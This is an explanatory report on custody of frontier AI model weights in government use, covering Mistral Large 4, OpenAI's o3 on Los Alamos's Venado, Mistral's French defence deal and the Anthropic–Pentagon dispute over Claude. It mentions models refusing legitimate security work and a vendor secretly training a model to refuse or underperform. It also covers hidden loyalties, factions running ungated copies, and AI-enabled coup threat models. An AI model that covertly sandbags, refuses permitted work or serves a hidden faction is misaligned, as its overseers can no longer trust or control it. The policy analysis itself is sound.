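# Who holds the weights when governments buy frontier AI models

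## What it means to hold a model's weights

Governments buy frontier AI models, the most capable systems on the market, from a handful of companies and use them for work ranging from routine paperwork to intelligence analysis and software security. They get access in one of three broad ways. A vendor-hosted model runs on machines belonging to the vendor or a cloud company working with it, and officials send requests to it. An agency-hosted model runs on machines that the government owns or controls. Officials may also reach one or more vendors' models through an intermediary platform, which is software from a third company or from the agency itself. Officials might not notice which arrangement they are using, but the arrangements differ in who could run the model without the checks that should control its use. That depends first on who has a copy of the model.

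### The file and the machine

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a vast body of text, images and practice tasks. Using the finished model is a separate process called inference. Software splits the user's request into tokens (short pieces of text), converts them to numbers and runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. This produces a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during inference, and the calculation does not require a connection to the company that trained the model.

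Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411_sm89_tp8_fp8*, an older Mistral model that a private user, aikitoria, posted online, consists of files of 15.4 gigabytes each and a small settings file. Anyone who can read such files can copy them without changing the originals.

Vendors of closed models rarely publish the size of their products, so the best example is a model that its maker has given away. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, 2026. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters. Engineers often store each parameter in one byte when they run a large model, which makes the sum easy:

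1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 trillion bytes, or about 1.05 terabytes.

An ordinary two-terabyte laptop drive would hold all of Mistral's Large 4 with almost half its space left over. The cloud company Spheron estimates that Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters, is about 675 gigabytes and takes one to two hours to download. At the same speed, Large 4 would take roughly an hour and a half to three hours.

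Running the model is harder than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A standard AI server has eight GPUs. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, one such server is enough for the 675-billion-parameter model. Large 4 at one byte per parameter would also fit, but tightly, with less than 80 gigabytes left for the text users are working on. Eight of the newer B200 chips, at about 180 gigabytes each, would leave close to 390 gigabytes.

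Mistral has also published a smaller version. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that it runs on four B200 or B300 chips. Four B200s have about 720 gigabytes of memory in total, so this version must use less than one byte per parameter.

The model's design reduces the computation needed at each step, but not the size of the file. Large 4 has 128 specialized subnetworks, or experts. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, only four of them, plus one that is always on, work at each step. About 52 billion parameters are active at a time, roughly 5% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so in normal use all of them have to stay loaded.

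A server of this class costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is beyond most households but well within the budget of a ministry, a contractor or a mid-sized company. Closed frontier models may be larger than Large 4. The weights of a model ten times its size would still fit on a few disks, but running it at one byte per parameter would take at least eight linked B200 servers. The need for this hardware limits who can use a copied model, but it is only a weak limit on governments and their suppliers, since they buy such machines anyway.

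### Where a gate can sit

A gate is any check that can stop or hold a request to a model. It can be in the weights, in the software around them, or in a decision by a person or office about who may use the model and for what. Large 4 has had all three kinds, so it can illustrate what happens to each when someone copies the weights.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and those refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's skills. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets. Other open models ranged from 51% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 94% (Kimi K3) on the same measure. These are Mistral's own measurements, and they describe the model as it left the company. Anyone who holds readable weights can weaken the refusals.

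The safety stack is the set of filters, monitors and rules that run around a model. It often includes classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests or answers and can block them. When Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, it said that vetted partners and state authorities would get "the same model with reduced moderation", along with expanded cyber capabilities. If the model was the same, at least part of the moderation sat outside the weights, where the company could reduce it for a government without reducing it for everybody else. But some of the difference may have been in the weights, since News.at describes a specialized variant for selected partners such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense.

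An approval step is simpler. Someone decided which partners counted as vetted, and only those partners could get the less moderated version. Inside an agency, the equivalent might be a supervisor's signature for certain tasks, or an account that only cleared staff can open.

Of these, a copied file includes only the trained refusals. A person who downloaded Large 4 on October 29 received its refusals, but not the filters that Mistral runs on its own service or Mistral's judgment about who should have access. The new holder can build its own safety stack and approval process, but has to choose to do so.

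Legal terms can still bind whoever holds the weights. Large 4 comes with a license, and News.at notes that anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial license from Mistral. Breaking that term may lead to a lawsuit, but the model will still run. Likewise, a clause in a government contract that forbids some use of a model is a promise about how people will behave, and it blocks that use only when someone builds a check that enforces it.

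### Five powers

"Control" is too loose a word for comparing purchases, because a government can control the building where a model runs and still be unable to change what the model refuses. Custody is easier to follow as five separate powers: having a readable copy of the weights, having machines that can run the model, changing the gate, seeing the logs (the records of who asked for what), and ending use. The table shows who holds each power under the two ways of using Large 4.

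| Power | Large 4 through Mistral's own service | Large 4 as a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | Mistral | Mistral and everyone who has downloaded it |
| Having machines to run it | Mistral | Whoever owns or rents a suitable server |
| Changing the gate | Mistral | The holder of the copy |
| Seeing the logs | Mistral; the customer can record its own requests | The holder, if it keeps any |
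| Ending use | Mistral or the customer | The holder alone |

The word "readable" matters in the first row because an encrypted file is useless without the key. A government may have a vendor's model on a machine in its own building and still lack a readable copy. The vendor also keeps the power to change the gate when it agrees to relax its filters for one customer, as Mistral did for state authorities during the preview. The customer gets a less restricted model, but the vendor can tighten the filters again the next day.

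An ungated copy is a running copy of a model to which the agreed gates do not apply. A party can run one on its own if it has a readable copy of the weights, machines to run it on, and the power to change the gate. A party that lacks any of these needs someone else's help. Whether anyone else finds out depends on who sees the logs.

That test leaves out the power to end use because this power is normally exercised afterwards. A vendor needs to know of a reason to shut off a model, so it still matters who can read the logs. Whoever holds the copy and the machines also tends to hold the power to end use. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". CNA also reports that this protects users from being cut off and means that anyone can use the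 model.

Few government purchases match either column of the table. In most, one party has the copy, another owns the machines, and a contract specifies who may change the gate, so who holds the weights depends on the details of each purchase.

### The government, the vendor and the faction

Three kinds of party could end up with an ungated copy. The government, as an institution, acts through people with lawful authority and answers to courts, legislatures and voters. The vendor is a company with owners, executives and a usage policy. A faction is a small group inside a government, a vendor or a contractor that acts without the institution's lawful authority. It might be a minister's inner circle, a few officers, or some executives and the engineers who answer to them.

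The faction is the hardest of these to deal with by contract, because contracts bind institutions and a faction by definition isn't acting for one. It also needs much less than the institution has. The agency holds five powers on paper, but in practice they belong to particular people, including an administrator who can read the storage, a manager who assigns the servers, an engineer who edits the filters, and an auditor who reads the logs. A faction has to recruit several of these people if they work in different offices, but it may not have to recruit anyone if they are one team under one boss.

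In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this could matter. They observe that a would-be ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who process orders and technicians who keep things running, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn others. AI systems able to do these people's work would make their consent unnecessary. The report describes several ways a small group could exploit this. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that others come to rely on. Or a group could have exclusive access to abilities that decide a struggle for power, such as cyber operations, weapons development and strategic planning.

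Exclusive access bears most directly on custody. An ungated copy is more dangerous in this respect when few others have a model as good, because rivals, courts and security services then have nothing comparable to respond with, and more dangerous still when nobody outside the group can read the logs. Anyone can download Large 4 and run it ungated, but this gives no one exclusive access because everyone else can download it too. That openness brings different risks, such as misuse by criminals. By contrast, very few people can reach a closed frontier model on a government's private servers, and they may have something that no one else in the country has.

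Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar forecast the effects of systems well beyond those of 2025, and there is no historical case of a coup that AI made possible. It would therefore be a stretch to conclude that an ungated copy of any model on sale in 2026 is enough to overthrow a government. Their argument seems more persuasive as a reason to settle custody early, because an agency that installs a model today also establishes the accounts, habits and contract terms under which it will receive much stronger ones. They treat both heads of state and company executives as people who might attempt a coup, so their argument does not favor the government or the vendor.

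A serious counterargument is that an elected government should not need a company's permission to do lawful things. Voters did not choose the vendor's executives and cannot remove them. The company may misjudge a situation it knows little about, or come under pressure from investors or a foreign state, and a government that has built its work around one model can lose access when it most needs it. The US Department of Defense made this argument in its 2026 dispute over the model Claude, when it complained of a vendor's "operational veto".

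Mistral makes a commercial version of the same case, arguing that refusals set by a provider can block legitimate security research and that losing a capability during an incident can itself be a security risk. Its evidence is a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, while by Mistral's account several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral sells an alternative to those models, and one test is weak evidence of how often refusals obstruct government work. Still, restrictions designed for the general public will plausibly sometimes block officials doing lawful work.

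The reply is convincing about the government as an institution but barely addresses the faction. If an agency becomes fully independent of its vendor and gives the copy of the weights, the servers, the filters and the logs to one small office, that office no longer depends on anyone else. The agency could instead keep the weights and divide the other powers, for instance by sending the logs to an inspector general, the internal watchdog that many US agencies have. This works only as long as the people at the top cannot replace the watchdog at will. A vendor's check on a government has a similar weakness, because the staff who operate it answer to the vendor's executives.

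The vendor still has the model after any government purchase. Unlike a vehicle, a model's weights are copied when they are delivered, so the original stays where it was. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 publicly and still runs the model for paying customers, at a list price of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. The vendor of a closed model keeps a readable copy, machines to run it on and the power to change the gate on its own premises, whether the government's copy is in the vendor's cloud, in a government building or behind another company's software. It also keeps the logs of what its own staff do. A faction inside the vendor therefore has everything it needs to run an ungated copy, subject only to whatever internal controls the vendor has. Deleting the government's copy does not affect the original. Escrow, the deposit of an asset with a third party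 for release on agreed conditions, does not affect it either, and adds one more holder. The choice of arrangement can change whether anyone besides the vendor can run the model ungated, and who would know if someone did.

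## Copies on government computers: Los Alamos and the French armed forces

Vendors of closed models rarely let the weights leave their own data centers or those of a cloud partner. One well-documented exception is an OpenAI model that runs on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The French armed forces have an agreement with Mistral that may also let them run its models on their own computers, though much less about it is public.

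### How o3 reached a classified supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on January 30 that it would install OpenAI's newest o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer it had opened in April 2024. These "reasoning" models work through a problem step by step before answering. The laboratory already planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in New Mexico, would share it.

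OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another o-series model. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* also describes a joint deployment. Neither explains what Microsoft would do. Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing at the time, but Venado already had its own chips, so Microsoft may have contributed software or engineers. If its employees handled the installation, they may also have had access to the weights.

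An OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox feature, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026, months after the delivery, and the feature gives no source for the story. Los Alamos and OpenAI do not mention it in their own announcements, and it has no first-hand confirmation. It is plausible, though, since carrying disks by hand is an ordinary way to get data into a closed system, and a model with a trillion parameters fits on a laptop drive.

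At a company event in December 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, said that OpenAI had "installed one of our frontier models" on Venado, which he called a classified supercomputer that the national laboratories operate (transcript of OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, 2025). The laboratories therefore have a copy of the model on their own machine, not just a connection to OpenAI's servers.

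Accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to the classified network. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated May 8, describes the move as under way, while Vox puts it in August and reports that researchers used the model for a wide range of science before then. The move was complete by August 28, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3 on the classified network for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, published nearly the same text (NNSA, 2025), but wrote "latest o-series reasoning models" where the laboratory had named o3.

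Venado could run many copies of a model like this at once. The laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU. Nvidia sells this chip with at least 96 gigabytes of fast GPU memory, so the total is easy to estimate:

2,560 chips × 96 gigabytes = 245,760 gigabytes, or about 246 terabytes.

That is enough for more than 230 copies of Mistral's Large 4 at one byte per parameter. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but anyone who controlled Venado would have enough hardware for it.

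### Newer models and newer terms

OpenAI's public statements do not show that Venado has received a newer model. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published on July 22, the company wrote only that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" there. Its commercial models had advanced well before then. At the December 2025 event, Weil listed the successors to o1 as o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The laboratory may have replaced o3 without announcing it, since it has little reason to publicize changes to a classified machine. If it has not, researchers with access to some of the country's most sensitive data are using a model several versions behind the one available to the public.

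Vox reported in April 2026 that Los Alamos also planned to start up two new computers designed for AI that summer, Mission and Vision, one of them for weapons research. OpenAI did not say in July whether its weights would go onto either machine.

The new terms OpenAI announced mostly concern access through its own services. They are part of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million of access to Codex, its coding tool. It also offered participating researchers up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, normally on the vendor's machines.) The discount gives the laboratories a good reason to do their unclassified work on vendor-hosted models, which are also likely to be newer.

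An earlier memorandum between OpenAI and the U.S. Department of Energy left the terms of specific projects to later agreements, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Other suppliers are joining. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI alongside Anthropic, Google and xAI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (May 2026) reported that Reflection AI would provide models to the national laboratories. Reflection specializes in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the laboratories run those models on their own machines, they won't need to ask a vendor for a readable copy.

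### A government copy in a contractor's hands

The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, but Triad National Security runs it under a contract with the NNSA. Triad was formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle. Other contractors run Livermore and Sandia. The department calls such sites "government-owned, contractor-operated". The practice goes back to the Second World War, when the University of California managed Los Alamos for the army.

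Vox puts the laboratory's staff at around 18,000. The government owns Venado and sets the mission, but nearly all of the staff work for the contractor, Triad, rather than the federal government. They presumably include the people who administer Venado and hold its passwords. When Weil said that the national laboratories operate the machine, he was describing the work of Triad's employees.

This arrangement has mixed effects on the risk from a faction. If a few officials in Washington wanted to use the model for something outside the law or the agreed rules, they would need help from administrators in New Mexico, who work for another organization and might refuse or report them. But the department pays Triad and decides whether to extend its contract, so Triad's managers would be under pressure to cooperate, especially if a claim of secrecy discouraged them from asking anyone else.

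A faction could also form inside the contractor. If one team there runs the storage, the model software and the access records, it may be able to misuse the model without help from Washington. Federal officials oversee the laboratory, and its staff go through background checks before working on classified systems. These protections are real but general, and background checks are better at finding people who might pass secrets to a foreign state than at detecting a team that misuses a tool it has permission to run.

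Sharing Venado among three laboratories adds users, some of whom might notice if something were wrong. According to Vox, they use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. An account of that kind lets a scientist ask questions, but not copy the weights, change a filter or see what anyone else has asked.

### What the two sides have not disclosed

Los Alamos and OpenAI have announced the project but have not published the agreement, and their announcements omit most of the details needed to determine who has custody of the weights.

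Encryption could make the largest difference to whether the laboratory has a readable copy of the weights. OpenAI may have delivered them encrypted, but the software has to decrypt them to run the model, so the key has to be available on or near Venado. If the laboratory's administrators hold the key, or can read the machine's memory while the model is running, they can get a readable copy. Special hardware can keep the key from them, and Google uses vendor-locked machines of this kind to run its Gemini models at disconnected sites. Venado is a general-purpose scientific computer that the laboratory had run for about a year when o3 arrived, which suggests that its administrators have full control of it. They can therefore probably get a readable copy, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said who holds any keys.

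OpenAI said in January 2025 that its support for nuclear security work would include "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The review sounds like an approval step for whole projects. OpenAI did not say who would do the reviewing, whether they could veto a project, or whether anyone would check individual requests.

OpenAI also did not say whether it supplied its safety systems with the weights. The laboratory would have received o3's trained refusals, which are part of the weights, unless OpenAI prepared a special version, but it would have to run any classifiers itself. Those classifiers might block legitimate work, because vendors build them partly to stop dangerous questions about nuclear and biological weapons, and Venado's users have lawful reasons to ask some of those questions. OpenAI could have supplied looser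 classifiers or relied on the laboratory's own procedures instead, but the public announcements do not show which it did.

A review of use cases may also cover less than it seems to. At the December event, Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, said that humans there are always in the loop. He then described workflows the laboratory was building with AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). One agent decides which simulations to run, another sets them up, others run perhaps a thousand of them and analyze the output, and a scientist sees the result at the end. Spears did not say that this happens on Venado. If it does, a reviewer who approves one project could be approving thousands of requests that no person will read.

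Someone at Los Alamos almost certainly keeps logs, because US rules require agencies to monitor users on classified networks. The logs might contain every question and answer, or only the times when people logged in. Vox reports that the laboratory's computers have no outside connection, so OpenAI cannot read the logs over the internet. OpenAI researchers with security clearances might be able to read them on site, depending on terms that neither side has published.

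OpenAI also has less control over updates on Venado than on its own service, where it can replace a model or tighten a filter for all its customers at once. On Venado, people have to bring new files into the building and load them. If laboratory staff do the loading, they can decline an update, including one that makes the gate stricter. OpenAI still has some leverage, because the laboratory's copy falls further behind if the company doesn't supply a new one.

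The announcements do not cover what happens to the copy when the agreement ends. A disk used in a classified system does not normally leave it intact, so OpenAI is unlikely to get its files back. The laboratory would have to destroy them, and OpenAI would have to trust the laboratory's word or send a witness with a security clearance. The contract may well require the laboratory to delete the files, but outsiders have no way to know.

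### Mistral and the French ministry

Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so the French armed forces could have had readable copies without any agreement. It is less clear which models they use and on whose computers.

The French armed forces ministry's relationship with Mistral began with a memorandum in March 2025, which the ministry said its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed with a view to a "strategic rapprochement". A three-year framework agreement followed. The ministry gave formal notice of it on December 16, 2025 and announced it on January 8, 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, which relays the ministry's press release. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services,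 according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), a Reuters report. The commission's military division designs France's nuclear warheads, so it is the closest French counterpart to Los Alamos, though there is no public evidence that it uses Mistral's models for that work.

A framework agreement usually sets prices and conditions for orders that the customer places later, so each order could put a model in a different place. For example, an assistant for paperwork might run in a commercial data center, while a tool for intelligence analysts might run on a computer on a military base.

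The available evidence on hosting is second-hand. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) mentions on-premises and private deployments. gend.co's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*, a company blog post that summarizes Reuters, says the systems run on French infrastructure. "On-premises" normally means machines at the customer's own site, which would make those deployments agency-hosted. "French infrastructure" is vaguer and could mean either a ministry computer or a commercial data center in France, perhaps one that Mistral operates, which would make the deployment vendor-hosted. The military also has its own supercomputer, Asgard, which would be suitable for these models, but that is not evidence that they run there.

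Mistral's own account leaves this unclear. *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) lists joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also refers to the "industrialization of key products" for French defense and says the work ensures France's technological independence. Such research may produce models that only the ministry and Mistral have. Who holds a readable copy of those models would again depend on the contract, regardless of the public release of Large 4.

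AMIAD, which oversees the agreement, is the likely administrator. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces created the agency in May 2024. The ministry's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* reported that AMIAD had more than 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to have 300 by 2026, most of them at its technical center. According to *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, a profile by AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, the agency builds and deploys AI systems, supervises all the ministry's AI projects, and makes sure the technology is safe.

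The French arrangement is simpler than the American one, because state employees work with the model, with no operating contractor between them and the ministry. If the description is accurate, it is also more concentrated, since a single office of a few hundred people builds the systems, runs at least some of them and checks whether they are safe. A faction that controlled AMIAD might not need to persuade anyone outside it. The ministry may have other controls, such as inspectors or security officers with their own access to the logs, which would matter a great deal. Still, the case for separating the operator from the supervisor seems stronger here than at Los Alamos, where the two are at least formally separate.

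In its paper on AMIAD, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces said it wanted to keep deploying the best available tools while maintaining its sovereignty. On June 19, 2026, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an essential security interest of the nation. The ministry's announcement, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), refers to the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The designation may also make it easier to favor a French supplier, because EU treaties let member states depart from normal market rules to protect the essential interests of their security.

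### Why an agency would want its own copy

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to keep a model on government computers. A weapons scientist who asks why a certain component might fail reveals a possible weakness to anyone who can read the question. If a vendor or cloud company runs the machines, some of its employees may be able to read the question, or at least maintain the systems that store it. Giving those employees security clearances reduces the risk but still leaves more people with potential access. Vox reports that Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes because it does not want the data on an accessible network. The laboratory is therefore unlikely to send its questions to computers run by another organization.

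Continuity may be an even better reason. A vendor can change or retire a hosted model, and a scientist who repeats last year's analysis might get a different result without knowing why. A copy on the laboratory's own machine stays the same until the laboratory changes it. It also keeps working if a cable breaks, the vendor's data center fails or the vendor goes bankrupt. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how fast people had become dependent on the model. A tool that works only while it can reach a company's servers is a serious weakness for an army preparing for a major war by 2030.

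The third reason is that nobody outside the agency can switch the model off, which answers the Pentagon's objection to a vendor's veto. An agency with its own copy can dispute the contract in court while its staff keep using the model. The risk of a cut-off is greater for a foreign customer. A French ministry that relied on an American vendor could lose access if the US government restricted exports during a dispute with France.

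These reasons have different requirements. Secrecy requires machines that outsiders cannot reach. The government does not have to own them, since the Pentagon already accepts commercial clouds for data up to Secret, although a weapons laboratory may reasonably ask for more. Continuity requires a copy that keeps running, which could be encrypted if the key could not expire. Only full protection against a cut-off comes close to requiring readable weights, because the vendor could use any lock it controls to stop the model.

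Agency hosting also has drawbacks, since isolation makes a copy harder to update and can shut people out. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, several research projects lost access to the machine, according to Vox. The more serious drawback is that the vendor cannot act on misuse if it cannot see the logs or stop the model, the same limits that make agency hosting attractive. Some other body then has to be able to see the logs and stop the model. At Los Alamos, this could be the NNSA's federal staff, with OpenAI's cleared researchers taking part in any change to the gate. The published announcements do not show whether either group has that role.

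### Who holds each power

The table sets out what public sources support. "Probably" marks an inference from how the machines or the agencies work.

| Power | OpenAI's model on Venado | Mistral's models in the French armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Having a readable copy | OpenAI. Laboratory staff probably can get one, but who holds any keys is unknown | Anyone, for models that Mistral has released. For other models, Mistral; whether the ministry has one is unknown |
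| Having machines to run it | The Department of Energy, through Triad's staff. OpenAI has its own | The ministry, at its own sites. Who runs any other machines is unknown. Mistral has its own |
| Changing the gate | Unknown. Triad's administrators probably have the technical means | The holder, for a downloaded copy. Otherwise unknown, though AMIAD oversees the agreement |
| Seeing the logs | The laboratory, probably. Access for the NNSA or OpenAI is unknown | Unknown. AMIAD probably sees those for systems that it runs |
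| Ending use | The department and the laboratory. OpenAI probably cannot do it from outside | The ministry. Mistral can stop its services, but not a downloaded copy |

The most important entries for Los Alamos are also the least certain. If Triad's administrators can read the weights and change the software around them, a few people there could run an ungated copy, and OpenAI might never find out. If the key is in locked hardware, they would need OpenAI's help. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and a scientist using the model at Livermore would probably not notice the difference.

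The stakes with o3 itself are probably modest. The model dates from spring 2025, and anyone can now download open models that are likely at least as capable, so an ungated copy would give its holder little that others lack. A newer closed model installed on the same terms would raise the stakes, because the laboratory might then have something that very few people outside OpenAI could match. OpenAI and the laboratory could publish who holds the keys and who reads the logs without disclosing anything about the weapons work.

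## Claude in the Pentagon's classified cloud

Outsiders know much more about who controls Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside the Pentagon than about who controls o3 at Los Alamos, because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in March 2026. They disputed whether the company was a danger to military systems, so both had to explain who ran the model, who could change it and who could switch it off. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on August 27.

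Most of the technical facts in the order come from Anthropic's own staff, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public-sector business. That would normally be a reason for caution, but his account is probably right on the main points. The Pentagon and its contractors use the systems he described, and the Pentagon did not contradict him despite having a strong interest in doing so.

### How the model got there

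US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. Officials access the models through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, such as the data company Palantir.

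According to Lin's order, Anthropic only supplied the finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (the company holding the main contract), and others did the rest of the installation. Outside cloud companies appear to have run the machines. This was therefore a vendor-hosted arrangement, but Anthropic had far less access than that term implies.

To change Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a new model that would replace the old one completely. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then ran their own security tests and evaluations. Testers gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic answered questions and responded to feedback, but it did not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon decided when a new model went into use.

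A model in use did not learn from its users or change by itself. Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what officials typed into it.

Lin compared Claude Gov's protections with the three layers in the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the commercial model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov kept some of these protections. Its monitoring system gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The system's value therefore depends on whether anyone with the authority to act reads the scores, and the order does not establish who does.

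Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two prohibitions at the center of the dispute. Lin called the policy a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon was complying with the two prohibitions.

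### The demand for any lawful use

While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

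Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons for the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The company thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so "lawful" was not enough of a limit. On weapons, it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. The first argument is about what governments should be allowed to do, while the second is about the product, which the vendor knows better than its customer. The Pentagon rejected both as reasons for a restriction in the contract.

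In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without limits.

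Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3, he signed formal designations under two laws. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar, somewhat more broadly worded power.

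These orders also showed in practice who could end the government's use of Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access, and within a week Treasury staff could no longer use it. None of them needed Anthropic's help. The Pentagon gave itself longer, with its chief information officer ordering the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline would have fallen on September 1, and on August 27 Lin was still writing about the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". The long transition suggests that the Pentagon could in principle stop using Claude whenever it liked, but had work that depended on the model.

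### An "operational veto"

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military by insisting on limits stricter than the law. He also called the model a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The memo got important facts wrong, but it contains a better argument than Anthropic's supporters tend to admit.

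One objection is that unelected executives should not decide what a government may lawfully do. Anthropic's executives may be right about autonomous weapons, but they would have the same power if they were wrong, and the next vendor might set limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike.

A contract can also hold up an operation without any technical switch, because officials usually try to keep to the contracts they sign. If a commander has a lawful mission that might count as "mass surveillance" under a vendor's policy, someone has to work out what the phrase means before the mission goes ahead. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin regarded this as an offer to make the policy more flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other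 role in operational decisions. But a commander with ten minutes to act would reasonably see the call as asking a company for permission. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side in one of the cases, similarly writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

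The black-box argument is harder to answer, because it does not depend on remote access. Nobody can list everything a model will do by reading its weights, as an engineer might try to do by reading the code of ordinary software. A vendor could secretly enforce its limits by training the next version to refuse certain work or do it badly. Testers would find this only if their tests happened to trigger it. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This resembles the hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, except that the model would serve its maker's policies instead of an ambitious politician.

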